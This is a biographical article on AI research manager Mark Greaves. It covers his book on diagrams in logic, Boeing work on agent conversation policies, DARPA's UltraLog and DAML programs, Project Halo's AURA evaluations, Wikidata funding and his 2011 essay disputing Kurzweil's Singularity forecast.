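# Mark Greaves: His Career and Views in Artificial Intelligence

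## Training in philosophy, the book on diagrams, and software agents at Boeing

Mark Greaves is an American research manager in artificial intelligence (AI). He trained as a philosopher, wrote a book on the place of diagrams in logic, and then went into industrial research on programs that exchange messages with one another. Since then he has mostly chosen and managed other people's research, first at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, then at Vulcan, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, and then at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. He is now Executive Director of AI and Advanced Computing at Schmidt Sciences, which funds scientific research.

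*Mark Greaves*, the staff biography from his employer, Schmidt Sciences, gives the order of these posts and his three degrees, but it has no dates and omits Boeing. His name appears with a Boeing affiliation on *Designing conversation policies using joint intention theory* (1998), by Smith, Cohen and colleagues. The author notes to *Agents for the Masses?* (1999), by Bradshaw, Greaves and colleagues, list him in the natural language processing group of Boeing's Applied Research and Technology division, and the article's reference list dates his Stanford dissertation to 1997. The Ontolog Forum's *Ontolog invited Speaker Presentation* (2005), a notice for a talk he gave to an online community, lists him at DARPA in May 2005.

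| Degree or post | Date | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| BA in cognitive science, Amherst College | No date | Later biography only (Schmidt Sciences) |
| MS in computer science, UCLA | No date | Later biography only (Schmidt Sciences) |
| PhD in philosophy, Stanford University | Dissertation 1997 | Document of the time (Bradshaw and colleagues) |
| Boeing, research on software agents | 1998 and 1999 at least | Documents of the time (Smith and colleagues; Bradshaw and colleagues) |
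| DARPA, program manager | In post in May 2005 | Document of the time (Ontolog Forum) |
| DARPA, director of the Joint Logistics Technology Office | No date | Later biography only (Schmidt Sciences) |
| Vulcan, Director of Knowledge Systems | After DARPA | Later biography only (Schmidt Sciences) |
| PNNL, senior leader in AI and data analytics | After Vulcan | Later biography only (Schmidt Sciences) |
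| Schmidt Sciences, Executive Director | Present post | Employer's current page (Schmidt Sciences) |

His exact role at Boeing is a little unclear. According to the 2005 notice, he had led advanced programs in software agent technology at Phantom Works, Boeing's research division. But in 1999 Jeffrey Bradshaw led Boeing's Intelligent Agent Technology program, and the author note for Greaves described Greaves as a member of a group. He may well have taken on the larger job afterwards.

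Knowledge representation, ontologies and software agents recur throughout his work. Knowledge representation means writing facts and rules in a formal language so that a program can draw conclusions from them. For example, from the rule that every purchase order has a buyer and the fact that item 17 is a purchase order, the program can conclude that item 17 has a buyer. An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a subject (orders, buyers, suppliers) and the relations between them, which different programs can share. A software agent, in the sense of the 1990s and 2000s, is a program that acts for a user or an organisation and exchanges messages with other programs. These agents had no language models, so developers had to specify in advance everything one agent could interpret in another's messages.

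### Diagrams as proof

Most formal proof systems use only sentences. A teacher who draws a figure on the board usually offers it as an aid to understanding, not as part of the proof. Greaves's dissertation asked how this came about, and Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information published his book of the same title, *The Philosophical Status of Diagrams*, in 2002. According to the publisher's description, the book follows the use of diagrams in logic and geometry from antiquity to the work of David Hilbert in the early twentieth century. It concludes that today's low opinion of diagrams owes more to history and inherited philosophy than to any technical conflict with modern logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Diagrams* gives a stronger version of the conclusion, that whether someone invents or accepts a system of diagrams reflects whether that person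 accepts a certain metaphysics, meaning a view about what kinds of things exist.

The long argument over Euclid illustrates the idea. Euclid's proofs refer to particular drawn triangles but establish results about all triangles. Leibniz held in 1704 that the force of such a proof owes nothing to the figure. Kant, later in the century, saw something deep in how geometers reason from a particular constructed figure to a general truth. In 1882 Moritz Pasch, who gave elementary geometry its first modern axioms, insisted that deduction must be independent of figures altogether. They all had the same text and drawings, so the reliability of the drawings can't fully explain why they disagreed. Someone who thinks geometry is about shapes in space will see a drawn triangle as a specimen of the subject, while someone who thinks it is about whatever satisfies the axioms will see one case among many.

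The rival, more practical explanation is that diagrams mislead people and can't express enough. A syllogism shows why this is a real concern. From "no whales are fish" and "some sea animals are whales" it follows that some sea animals are not fish. Leonhard Euler, the eighteenth-century mathematician, drew each class as a circle, with one circle inside another for "all" and two separate circles for "no". So the whale circle is separate from the fish circle, and the sea-animal circle overlaps the whale circle. The premises don't determine where the sea-animal circle lies in relation to the fish circle, but a drawing has to put it somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams* explains that Euler had to draw three separate cases for a syllogism of this form. A reader may conclude that no sea animals are fish if those two circles are drawn apart, or that all fish are sea animals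 if the fish circle is drawn inside the sea-animal circle. Neither statement follows from the premises, and both are false.

John Venn repaired much of this in 1881. He drew all the possible overlaps first, committing himself to nothing, and then shaded any region that a premise declares empty. Charles Peirce, about twenty years later, added an "x" for "something is here". With both devices the syllogism goes through in one drawing:

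1. Draw three overlapping circles for whales, fish and sea animals.
2. Shade the overlap of whales and fish, because no whales are fish.
3. Put an "x" in the overlap of sea animals and whales. The fish circle cuts that overlap in two, and the shading already fills one part, so the "x" has to go in the other.
4. The "x" now sits inside the sea animals and outside the fish, which is the conclusion.

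In 1994 the logician Sun-Joo Shin proved that a tidied version of this system is sound (it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion) and complete (it reaches every conclusion that follows). This version has the same power as monadic predicate logic, the part of logic that covers properties of single things but not relations between them. Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy, who began the modern study of diagrammatic proof, saw "no principled distinction" between reasoning systems that use text and those that use diagrams. Their teaching program, Hyperproof, combined the two.

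Still, some diagram systems fail however carefully the diagrams are drawn. If four people form four committees, each leaving out a different person, any three committees have a member in common, but nobody sits on all four. Circles can't represent this correctly. Helly's theorem states that if every three of four convex regions in the plane share a point, then all four do. Circles are convex, so any drawing that shows the threefold overlaps also shows a fourfold one, and a reader will wrongly infer that someone sits on all four committees. Oliver Lemon and Ian Pratt used the theorem to show that Euler's circles can lead to a false conclusion even when someone has drawn everything correctly.

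That result counts against Euler's circles and similar systems but not against diagrams in general, and later work has mostly favoured Greaves on this point. In an analysis published in 2008, Ken Manders found that Euclid took from a figure only those features that survive a slight distortion of the drawing, such as one angle lying inside another. Euclid never inferred an equality from a figure without separate support. Nathaniel Miller in 2007 and John Mumma in 2010 each turned Euclid's practice into a formal system with explicit rules. If Euclid's diagrams can meet modern standards, unreliability alone doesn't explain why mathematicians gave them up.

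The historical half of Greaves's thesis is harder to establish, because showing that diagrams could have been kept does not show that metaphysics drove them out. They may have become too complicated. Each gain in expressive power, from Euler to Venn to Peirce, added more arbitrary marks and made the diagrams harder to take in at a glance, and Peirce himself complained of the complexity. A mathematician with no metaphysical commitments might reasonably prefer sentences to diagrams that need a set of rules to interpret.

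Folina (2003), in *Mark Greaves. The Philosophical Status of Diagrams*, reviewed the book in *Philosophia Mathematica*, and a second review, *The philosophical status of diagrams* (2004), appeared in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. Each was five pages long. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, by Shin, Lemon and Mumma, cites the book in an endnote on why logicians neglected diagrams for so long, while the main text focuses on the formal results.

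### Rules for conversations between programs

At Boeing, Greaves worked on the languages software agents use to send each other messages. An agent communication language attaches a label, such as REQUEST or INFORM, to each message to mark what the sender is doing with it. The hope was that agents could then work together even if their developers had never coordinated. In practice, the labels did not always make the sender's purpose clear. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of an agent that needs four widgets by tomorrow. It can send a REQUEST with the content "Send me four widgets by tomorrow", or an INFORM with the content "I want you to send me four widgets by tomorrow". The grammar and literal meaning of the INFORM allow it to serve as a request, but an agent that treats it only as information could record the sender's wish and ship nothing.

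People understand indirect requests from context, as the title *Agent A, Can You Pass the Salt?* (1998), by Holmback, Greaves and Bradshaw, illustrates. For programs, the Boeing group proposed a rule modelled on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, under which each message should carry the label that most directly names the intended act. They judged directness by logical strength. An agent that wants widgets should send a REQUEST rather than just state its wish, because fulfilling the REQUEST includes learning of the wish, but a receiver can learn of the wish without sending any widgets. The article acknowledges that the rule restricts what a developer may put in the body of a message.

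A sequence of messages can be ambiguous even when each message is well labelled. Boeing's agent system, KAoS, used conversation policies, which were explicit rules limiting which messages agents could send one another and when. The agents agreed on a policy before they started talking. One part of each agent, the conversation handler, worked out which moves the policy permitted at that point and checked the outgoing message. Another part, which the developer wrote, chose among the permitted moves. KAoS expressed each policy as a finite-state machine, or transition net, a small chart in which circles stood for the stages of a conversation and arrows for the messages that led from one stage to the next. In the chart for offers, agent A sends an offer, and agent B accepts, declines or stays silent.

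Smith and colleagues, including Greaves, found that an early version of the offer chart allowed two incompatible readings of B's silence. On one, A should go ahead unless B declines, like a bystander who says "Let me help you" to someone carrying packages and opens the door without waiting for a reply. On the other, which KAoS used, silence past a time limit counts as a refusal, so agents don't have to answer large numbers of junk offers. They found the ambiguity by defining each message in terms of the beliefs and commitments it creates. An offer like the bystander's commits A very weakly, since A can drop the task, or finish it, without telling B. For demanding jobs they therefore substituted a "standing offer", in which A becomes committed only once B has replied that it is committed to having A do the job. After that, each must tell the other if the job is done, has become impossible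 or no longer matters.

Charts of this kind are easy to draw and program, and the Boeing group thought them adequate for simple agents with routine business. But the group objected that a chart fixes the exact order of messages and leaves little room for anything else, such as the conversation's larger goal, timing or security. Suppose a supplier's agent offers four widgets at a stated price. The buyer's agent asks whether the offer will still stand at noon, the supplier's agent confirms that it will, and the buyer's agent accepts. This is a normal sale, but it breaks the rules because the offer chart has no arrow for the question. A designer could add one, and then more for questions about payment and delivery times, but there would always be other questions to add.

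Bradshaw, Greaves and colleagues proposed defining a policy as a set of constraints instead. Some would be very general (a contract conversation must include a negotiation phase) and others very specific (a certain type of question must receive an answer or an error message). For the widget sale, it might be enough to require that no acceptance comes before an offer, that every offer has an expiry time, and that the agents take turns. These constraints would allow the noon question even if no one had foreseen it. A policy could also name a few landmarks, such as "an offer has been made" and "an offer has been accepted", and let the agents decide how to get from one to the next. But an agent without a script needs more sophisticated reasoning and more computing power to decide what to send next.

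*Modeling agent conversations with colored petri nets* (1999), from a workshop on conversation policies that year, also judged finite-state charts insufficient for complex exchanges, mainly because they handle simultaneous activity badly. It recommended a different solution, coloured Petri nets, which are diagrams in which tokens move between places so that several things can be under way at once. These kept the readability of a picture but could express more. The Boeing group took a similar position and planned to build a Petri net component into its own design software.

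The design of that software, the Conversation Design Tool, drew on the philosophy of diagrams. Its planned users were developers with little training in logic, who would check a policy by moving between formulas and diagrams, with rules to carry results soundly from one to the other. The group meant to build it on OpenProof, a Stanford framework for reasoning that combines the two, and the article cites Greaves's dissertation as one source for the approach. In 1999 the tool was still a design. The group had not settled on its components and called some of their conclusions tentative, and the article reports no trial in which constraints outperformed charts. The case for constraints rested on examples like the interrupted offer, which show what a fixed chart leaves out but not whether ordinary developers could have worked with constraints instead.

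Greaves also edited the collection *Issues in Agent Communication* (2000) with the computer scientist Frank Dignum. It is presumably one of the "two books" in his 2005 biography, along with the book on diagrams. By 2000, DARPA, his next employer, was already funding part of the Boeing work through a program on the control of agent-based systems. The analysis of offers and silences left out a large problem, because Smith and colleagues had assumed that the agents shared an ontology and used the same symbols for the same things. Agents that different companies had built for different purposes would usually have done neither.

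## Running research programs at DARPA, 2001 to 2005

Greaves was a program manager at DARPA from about the middle of 2001 until 27 May 2005. A DARPA program manager designs a research program, chooses and funds its teams, and judges their results. Greaves managed the Advanced Logistics Project and its successor, UltraLog, in which large groups of software agents planned military supply. From June 2003 he also managed the DARPA Agent Markup Language program (DAML). It addressed a problem his Boeing group had set aside, which is that agents from different developers rarely share an ontology. Other people had started all three programs, so his contribution lies mainly in how he ran them.

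### Supply planning under attack

DARPA began the Advanced Logistics Project in 1996 as an $80 million effort, according to *The DARPA advanced logistics project* (2003). DARPA wanted software that could track supplies, plan from the current situation and replan when the situation changed. The resulting software, the Cognitive Agent Architecture or Cougaar, splits the job among many agents, which find one another through directories. For example, the agent for a tank battalion might look up a fuel supplier's agent and place an order. The supplier's agent would then work out what it needed to order. If a road closes, the agents that depend on it can revise their part of the plan.

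Such a system has many parts that can fail. UltraLog's developers acknowledged in *Extending the limits of DMAS survivability* that distributed agent systems had typically been unreliable "even in well-controlled environments", and UltraLog was supposed to work in a war. DARPA's call for proposals, *Ultra Log* (2000), named Todd Carrico as technical contact, and the agency expected to spend about $90 million over four years. The target was for more than 1,000 agents to keep working through the equivalent of 180 days of a major regional war, under physical and electronic attack, with up to 45 percent of the information infrastructure gone. The system could lose at most 20 percent of its capabilities and 30 percent of its performance. Independent "red teams" would attack it, and DARPA would consider paying for hostile agents to infiltrate it.

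The prototype reached the intended size. *A Framework to Control Emergent Survivability of Multi Agent Systems* (Helsinger, Kleinmann and Brinn, 2004) reported 1,092 agents on more than 85 machines. The agents' plan for a 180-day deployment had over 250,000 elements. The three engineers, from the contractor BBN Technologies, thought it impossible to predict what each agent would do, so they tried to keep the system as a whole stable. Software sensors measured how well the system was coping, and agents followed a "playbook" of rules. One rule changed an agent's operating mode when its processor was overloaded and its work was falling behind.

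To measure a "20 percent loss", the team combined many measurements into a single score, weighted 58 percent for capability and 42 percent for performance. Most of the capability score depended on whether the plan was complete and correct, with the near-term part of the plan weighted at 85 percent and the far-term part at 15 percent. A damaged system could therefore lose much of its long-range plan and still score fairly well. This weighting suits a commander who needs fuel this week, but it probably also made the target easier to reach than the percentages alone suggest.

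It is unclear whether UltraLog met the target. Helsinger and colleagues explained how it was scored, but a final result against the two limits is harder to find. Carrico and Greaves (2007), in *Agent Applications in Defense Logistics*, followed Cougaar from its first experiments to its commercialisation. *Darpa's Crisis Code* (2005), a Military.com article published after Hurricane Katrina, was less favourable. It described the software as almost perfectly suited to such a disaster but regrettably not in wider use, and reported that DARPA had stopped the funding in 2004. An unnamed former Cougaar programmer hoped something useful would come of the "quarter billion" spent. That figure rests on this one person's word and is about $80 million more than the two projects' combined announced budgets. The software remained available as open source.

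### How the DAML markup works

James Hendler, a computer scientist, started DAML while he was a DARPA program manager. It was the American government's part in the Semantic Web, the project of adding machine-readable meaning to web pages and data. In the program description, DARPA argued that agents were held back because they could not understand web pages written for people, and proposed that humans "meet the computer half way" by attaching machine-readable labels to their data. The program officially began in August 2000 and had passed to Murray Burke by March 2002 (Dean 2002, *DARPA DAML Program*). In *New DAML Program Manager* (2003), Burke announced that he would leave on 6 June and that Greaves, who had already used DAML in UltraLog, would take over. The program then had 23 research teams (DARPA 2003).

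In October 2003 Greaves showed the team leaders an example of the markup. His slides, *DAML PI Meeting Kickoff* (2003), contain part of a file about the 125-FSB, a forward support battalion, which is an army unit that supplies combat troops. On an ordinary web page the battalion could write "Provide ammunition supply", and a person would understand it. The DAML file includes that sentence too, but surrounds it with labels that a program can use:

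- A *profile* describes the service. It gives the category "AmmunitionProvider", from a named scheme of military services, and names the 125-FSB as the provider.
- A *grounding* tells other programs how to reach the service. It gives the address of a technical description and specifies that the connection runs through Cougaar.
- A second service from the same battalion has the category "FuelSupplyProvider".

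An agent that needs ammunition can search for services in the first category, find the battalion and follow the grounding to place an order. Its developer doesn't have to give it a list of battalions in advance. The method works only if both sides use "AmmunitionProvider" in the same sense, which the shared ontology is meant to ensure. The labels refer to Cougaar throughout, so the file very likely came from UltraLog.

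If the ontology also states that every ammunition provider is a supply unit, a search for supply units will find the 125-FSB even though its file never uses the term. The Web Ontology Language (OWL), which grew out of DAML and a European language called OIL, could handle this kind of reasoning about classes. It was weaker on relations that pass through a third thing, and for those Greaves wanted a rule language. His sample rule places a battalion (B) in any area (A) where one of its companies (C) is operating:

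hasCompany(B, C) and operatesIn(C, A) → operatesIn(B, A)

So if one of the battalion's companies is in the northern sector, a program can infer that the battalion is operating there. Greaves began the rule with the words "in this database". The qualification matters because another database might place a battalion only where its headquarters is, and a program that merged the two without accounting for this difference would get some locations wrong. A common rule language would let the owners of each database publish its convention along with its data. DAML's researchers submitted such a language, SWRL, to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets web standards. SWRL never became a standard, although the 2009 revision of OWL can express this rule.

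### Standards and tools instead of big demonstrations

Greaves had limited time and a shrinking budget, and he wanted others to adopt the technology. He told the teams that DARPA's customers now included the contractors who sold information technology to the Defense Department, the offices that bought it, and the companies and allies whose systems had to connect with it. Success meant giving the early adopters among them what they needed. His model was Mosaic, the browser that helped make the web popular in the 1990s. He would therefore judge each team by the quality of its tools and its progress on public standards, and he required every team to explain how its technology would reach early adopters. He was "officially not interested" in paying for tools that did not fully support OWL.

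He was also ready to cut work. Greaves put a DAML experiment on hold in a slide that shows a collection of data on Afghanistan growing from 13,674 statements in October 2002 to more than a million the following April. The growth didn't impress him much, because he thought the experiment's hypothesis was badly formed and its measurements had no clear purpose. He also doubted that big demonstrations would persuade decision-makers to commit to the Semantic Web, though he still welcomed smaller ones. At a meeting planned for November 2004, each team was to demonstrate software that anyone could install from a public website.

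Two of his other doubts look more questionable now. He thought that in the near term too few people would use tools for translating between ontologies. Deferring those tools was a reasonable way to save money in 2003, but it put off a hard part of the problem. One database's "AmmunitionProvider" may be another's "Class V supplier" (Class V is the US military's term for ammunition), and someone has to establish that they match. He also doubted that query languages were worth pursuing except in connection with rules. SPARQL, a query language that W3C made a standard in 2008, became one of the most widely used parts of the Semantic Web, and people now use it to search Wikidata, the free database of facts.

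The standards half of the strategy soon had a success, when W3C approved OWL on 10 February 2004. Greaves told his teams in *DAML May 2004 PI Meeting Kickoff* (2004) that OWL had gone from a "DARPA-hard" research problem to an international standard in four years. Most of the credit belongs to people who came before him or worked outside the program. DARPA's *DAML Program* (2002) already described OWL as a success a year before he took over, and he acknowledged in October 2003 that others were by then largely driving the process. His own contribution is easier to see in the tools. By May 2004 a new public site, SemWebCentral, hosted 18 of the program's tools, including editors, validators and reasoning engines. The collection was smaller and more selective than the one on the program's older site, where DARPA (2004) counted more than 100 open-source tools and 280 ontologies.

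According to the same slides, DAML's funding fell by about half from 2003 to 2004 and by about half again in 2005. Official budgets confirm only the first cut. DARPA's *Department of Defense Fiscal Year (FY) 2005 Budget Estimates* (2004) lists $21.4 million for 2003 and $10.5 million for both 2004 and 2005. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2005) lowered the 2004 figure to $8.9 million, kept 2005 at $10.5 million and listed no funding for later years. Greaves may have been counting only money for his research teams, since the budget line also seems to have covered a related set of tools for converting older military software.

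### The successor program and his departure

Greaves did not want DARPA to "declare victory with DAML" and leave the field. In October 2003 he was planning a new program, SEE, which he hoped to present to DARPA's director in January. By the following May he had tentatively focused it on connecting the Defense Department's separate software systems quickly, under the question "What if integration was easy?" The program would have military partners from the start and better measurements and test problems, addressing his complaints about the DAML experiment. He told the teams to expect a call for proposals that autumn. He also pointed out that the European Union was about to invest €70 million over five years and that the centre of Semantic Web funding was moving to Europe.

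SEE seems never to have got past planning while Greaves was at DARPA. The abstract of his May 2005 talk to the Ontolog Forum offered only "a discussion of the requirements" for a new program, and he left two weeks later. In January 2006, the DAML home page listed the program as ending in early 2006 and announced no successor (DARPA, 2006). Two more managers, Bob Popp and Michael Pagels, had run the remainder of DAML.

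In his farewell message of 27 May 2005, *A New DAML Program Manager*, Greaves wrote that a DARPA program has done best "when the program manager loses control of the technology". He thought DAML had passed that point some time before, and estimated, without giving a source, that there was ten times as much Semantic Web development outside the program as it was funding directly. This fits what he had told his teams in 2003, that many of the projects he was hearing about had not come from DAML's own outreach. He was leaving for Project Halo, Paul Allen's long-term research project in knowledge representation, where he hoped to combine traditional expert systems with DAML's web-based ideas.

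### Did DAML exceed its goals?

The abstract of the Ontolog talk also claimed that DAML had "exceeded its original goals". Hendler's program description had set six tasks, so readers can check the claim against them.

| Original task | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Create a markup language | Achieved and surpassed, since the language became a main source of an international standard |
| Build tools that add the markup without getting in users' way | Many tools, but DARPA was still working on automated markup in February 2004 |
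| Build and test agent programs that use it | Partly achieved, for example in UltraLog |
| Measure productivity gains by experiment | Doubtful, since Greaves put the DAML experiment on hold in 2003 |
| Apply the tools to military and intelligence problems, moving towards large-scale use | Several pilot projects, including one on Air Force notices to airmen and others in the intelligence agencies |
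| Move the technology into commercial and military markets | Well under way by 2005, with the commercial outcome still open |

The claim is fair for the language but too generous for the program as a whole. The language became an international standard, which was more than the first task had asked for. But the fourth task would have shown whether the markup saved anyone time, and that can't be judged from the number of tools or the amount of outside development.

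When W3C approved OWL, DARPA also publicly predicted that web searches would return far more precise results and that web services would combine automatically into larger processes. Search improved enormously, but mostly because search engines got better at analysing links, ordinary text and users' behaviour. Combining services automatically from OWL descriptions never became common, and programmers kept writing most of those connections by hand.

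One can argue that the Semantic Web succeeded anyway, judging by what grew out of it. Large medical and biological vocabularies use OWL, so software can check them for contradictions. Search engines and other companies keep large networks of facts about people, places and things, called knowledge graphs, which draw a good deal on Semantic Web research. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that many websites now use to label products, events and recipes.

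But Schema.org is also good evidence for the sceptics. DAML's plan was for many communities to write their own ontologies and extend one another's, and for agents to reason across all of them. Schema.org is one fairly simple vocabulary, which the search companies set up, and site owners use it largely because it can improve how their pages appear in search results. Without that reward, a site owner would be writing careful markup so that somebody else's program may benefit later. Critics raised this objection in the early 2000s, and it has held up well. They also worried that people would label their pages carelessly or dishonestly. The 125-FSB is different because an army can order its units to describe themselves in the same terms. Ontologies have generally done best where one organisation or profession can agree on a vocabulary and pay people to maintain it.

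Language models have since weakened the original argument for markup on the open web. Hendler's plan assumed that programs could not interpret ordinary prose, so people had to label it. A current model can read "Provide ammunition supply" and act on it without a label. It may still need a reliable list of which battalions have ammunition, and formal data is still a good way to keep such facts consistent.

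## Working for Paul Allen: Project Halo, Wikidata and the essay on the Singularity

At Vulcan, Greaves led Project Halo, an attempt to build a program that could answer science questions nobody had prepared it for. Allen's long-term goal was a "Digital Aristotle", which would hold a large part of scientific knowledge and serve as a tutor for students and an assistant for researchers. A physics textbook contains the equations for working out how far a car travels as it speeds up steadily from 12 to 25 metres per second in six seconds, but not the answer, 111 metres, so a program that only looks things up won't find it. The program needs the equations in a form it can use, and it has to determine that they apply.

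Halo was already three years old when Greaves arrived. In 2002 Vulcan paid three teams to encode 70 pages of Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry, a first-year university course that American pupils can take at school. *Project Halo Update* (2010), an article by Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues including Greaves, reports that the programs got 30 to 50 percent of the exam questions right. Knowledge engineers, who specialize in formal languages, had encoded the pages and translated every exam question into logic by hand. According to Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo*, the cost was $10,000 a page, and the programs failed mainly because the knowledge engineers didn't understand enough chemistry. Vulcan had therefore decided by January 2004, more than a year before Greaves came, that scientists should enter the knowledge themselves. That decision shaped most of what Halo did under him.

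Greaves had hoped to combine expert systems of this kind with DAML's web-based ideas. Halo paid for extensions to Semantic MediaWiki, software that lets wiki contributors label the facts on a page so that programs can collect them. The developers of Halo's main system also provided for importing ontologies and Semantic Web data. But the two lines of work stayed largely separate. The knowledge in the main system when Vulcan tested it came from people working through textbooks by hand.

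### Encoding a textbook

That system was AURA, which SRI International, the University of Texas at Austin and Boeing built for Vulcan. A biologist using it might start from a sentence in the textbook about eukaryotic cells, the kind that have a nucleus:

1. The biologist underlines the important words, and AURA suggests matching concepts that it already has.
2. The biologist draws a diagram, with a node for the eukaryotic cell, a node for the nucleus and a line between them labelled "has part". The labels come from a fixed list that only the knowledge engineers can change.
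3. AURA turns the diagram into a logical rule, that every eukaryotic cell has a nucleus. The biologist can also mark the nucleus as sufficient, so that AURA will classify any cell with a nucleus as eukaryotic.

The diagram here is itself the formal statement, which is close to the view Greaves had defended in his book. He can't take credit for the design, though, because the developers carried it over from an earlier DARPA-funded system.

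Someone else then asks the questions, in a simplified English with short sentences and a restricted vocabulary. One exam-style question describes a cell under an electron microscope, with a cell wall, a nucleus and a large central vacuole, and offers four possible types of cell. AURA couldn't take a multiple-choice question whole. The user had to leave out the microscope, state the three facts and ask four separate questions, such as "Is it true that the cell is a Eukaryotic Cell?" AURA would correctly reply yes. But a plant cell is also eukaryotic, and an examiner would presumably want "plant cell" as the more specific answer. The user has to choose between the two true answers.

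### The test of 2008 and 2009

Vulcan hired BBN Technologies, one of the contractors on UltraLog, to run an independent evaluation in biology, chemistry and physics. In each subject one expert, who had worked with AURA's developers for months, encoded the selected pages. So did three newcomers, mostly graduate students, who had 20 hours of training and about 120 hours to do the work. AP teachers wrote new questions that the developers had not seen, and two other AP teachers marked the answers. Gunning and colleagues report these results for the experts' versions on the full set of new questions:

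| Subject | Pages encoded | Share of the AP syllabus | New questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 44 | 23% | 47% |
| Chemistry | 67 | 11% | 18% |
| Physics | 78 | 15% | 36% |

(The article's text puts physics at more than 40 percent, but its chart has 36.)

AURA scored 70 percent or more in every subject on questions that the experts could use for practice while encoding. Scores fell on new questions, most of all in chemistry, from 73 percent to 18. Gunning and colleagues explain that the chemist had fitted the knowledge too closely to the practice questions, and that AURA had no way to record procedures, which some of the new questions required.

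The newcomers' results were more encouraging, at least in biology. BBN and SRI had chosen 50 new questions per subject that suited AURA's abilities. On the biology set, one newcomer scored 21 percent after 120 hours and 60 percent after 300. An expert limited to 120 hours also scored 60 percent. A team of three biologists in India later encoded the same biology pages together and scored 75 percent on the full set of new questions, compared with the original expert's 47 percent. So people without training in logic could do the encoding if they had enough time, although the figure for extra time comes from one person.

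Gunning and colleagues concluded that AURA had reached or nearly reached a passing standard in biology and physics. That conclusion is generous, because the questions covered less than a quarter of each syllabus, users had rewritten them in simplified English, and people had to describe any diagrams for the program. The people typing in the questions also knew the right answers, so they could tell when a rewording had worked. Gunning and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scores an upper bound.

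Greaves made a stronger claim about cost. In an undated interview, Xconomy's *Vulcan’s “Digital Aristotle” Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions*, he said Halo had cut the price of encoding from $10,000 a page to $100 "with an increase in performance". A 1,000-page textbook would then cost $100,000 instead of $10 million. He was referring to a score of about 40 percent on AP questions in a 2006 experiment. That is in the middle of the range the first three teams had reached, though the experiment covered three subjects instead of one and students had done the encoding. The price looks optimistic too. In the later evaluation, the biology expert spent about 600 hours on 44 pages, so $100 a page would come to about $7 an hour. The newcomers' 120 hours would come to a more realistic $37 an hour, but at that point the newcomer whose progress the article follows was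 scoring 21 percent.

From 2010 Vulcan concentrated on biology, where AURA had done best, and on a more modest product, Inquire, an electronic version of the textbook *Campbell Biology* that could answer students' questions. Four biologists in India had encoded 40 percent of the book when Communications of the ACM described the project, and Vulcan planned to expand the team to 18. In a trial with three groups of 25 students, one group used the printed book, one used Inquire with question answering switched off, and one used the full version. Chaudhri, Cheng and colleagues (2013) reported in *Inquire Biology* that the last group did best. The design was fairly good, because including the second group separated the effect of the encoded knowledge from the appeal of a tablet. But it was one small trial, and the people who reported it, including Greaves, had worked on the product.

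### Wikidata and the two Allen institutes

Halo's support for Semantic MediaWiki probably had more lasting effects than AURA. One of that software's creators, Denny Vrandečić, went on to lead the development of Wikidata, which supports Wikipedia. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German organisation that built it, announced the project in March 2012 with €1.3 million in initial funding. Half came from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Google and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation gave a quarter each. Greaves, then the institute's vice president, said Wikidata would build on semantic technology that the institute had long supported.

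Wikidata now describes more than 100 million things, and both people and programs use it heavily. It kept the Semantic Web's idea of shared, machine-readable facts but did without most of the formal reasoning. Contributors can record two conflicting populations for a city, each with its source, and let users choose between them. This suits a database that thousands of volunteers edit, and it handles the clashing conventions that had worried Greaves at DARPA. The same approach would not have worked for AURA, which needed one consistent set of rules to draw conclusions from.

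The institute that paid for half of this is easy to confuse with today's Ai2, a large research organisation in Seattle with the same name. According to the 2012 announcement, Allen established the institute in 2010. Ai2 dates its own founding to 2014, when it opened under the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. Allen founded both, and some of Halo's researchers moved to Ai2, so the earlier institute was at least a forerunner, but it is unclear whether the two were legally the same organisation. The claim that Greaves co-founded Ai2 has little support. He was a senior officer of the earlier institute and may have helped set it up, but the announcement names only Allen as its founder, and Etzioni led Ai2 when it opened.

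Ai2 also continued Halo's work on science exams through Aristo, a project led by Peter Clark, who had worked on AURA. In 2019 Clark and colleagues reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that Aristo had correctly answered more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on a New York exam for 13- and 14-year-olds. The exam was easier than AP biology, but Aristo took the questions in their original wording. It relied mostly on language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text. AURA's designers had deliberately left out automatic reading because they expected no such method to come close to the precision that AP questions required, a judgement that was reasonable at the time but proved wrong within about a decade.

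### "The Singularity Isn't Near"

In October 2011, while Vulcan's biologists were still encoding *Campbell Biology*, Allen and Greaves published an essay called "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far outstrips our own, to follow in 2045 (*Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which technology improves exponentially. He calculates that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of its first years.

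Allen and Greaves began with hardware. They accepted that computers had improved exponentially but pointed out that running today's software faster doesn't make it smarter. A faster chess program, for example, plays better chess but still can't play any other game.

Somebody therefore has to create much better software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), a summary by a research group that studies AI forecasts, lists three ways to do it: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought duplication would fail without understanding. A complete drawing of a bird's anatomy doesn't explain how the bird flies, and a complete map of the brain's wiring would leave out what the neurons do and how their connections change. They also thought AI had a poor record of building from scratch. The best medical programs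 held immense detail about the human body but couldn't work out that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. That left the first way, understanding the brain. Without a deep science of cognition, they wrote in a passage reproduced by the argument map *Existential risk from AI*, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity".

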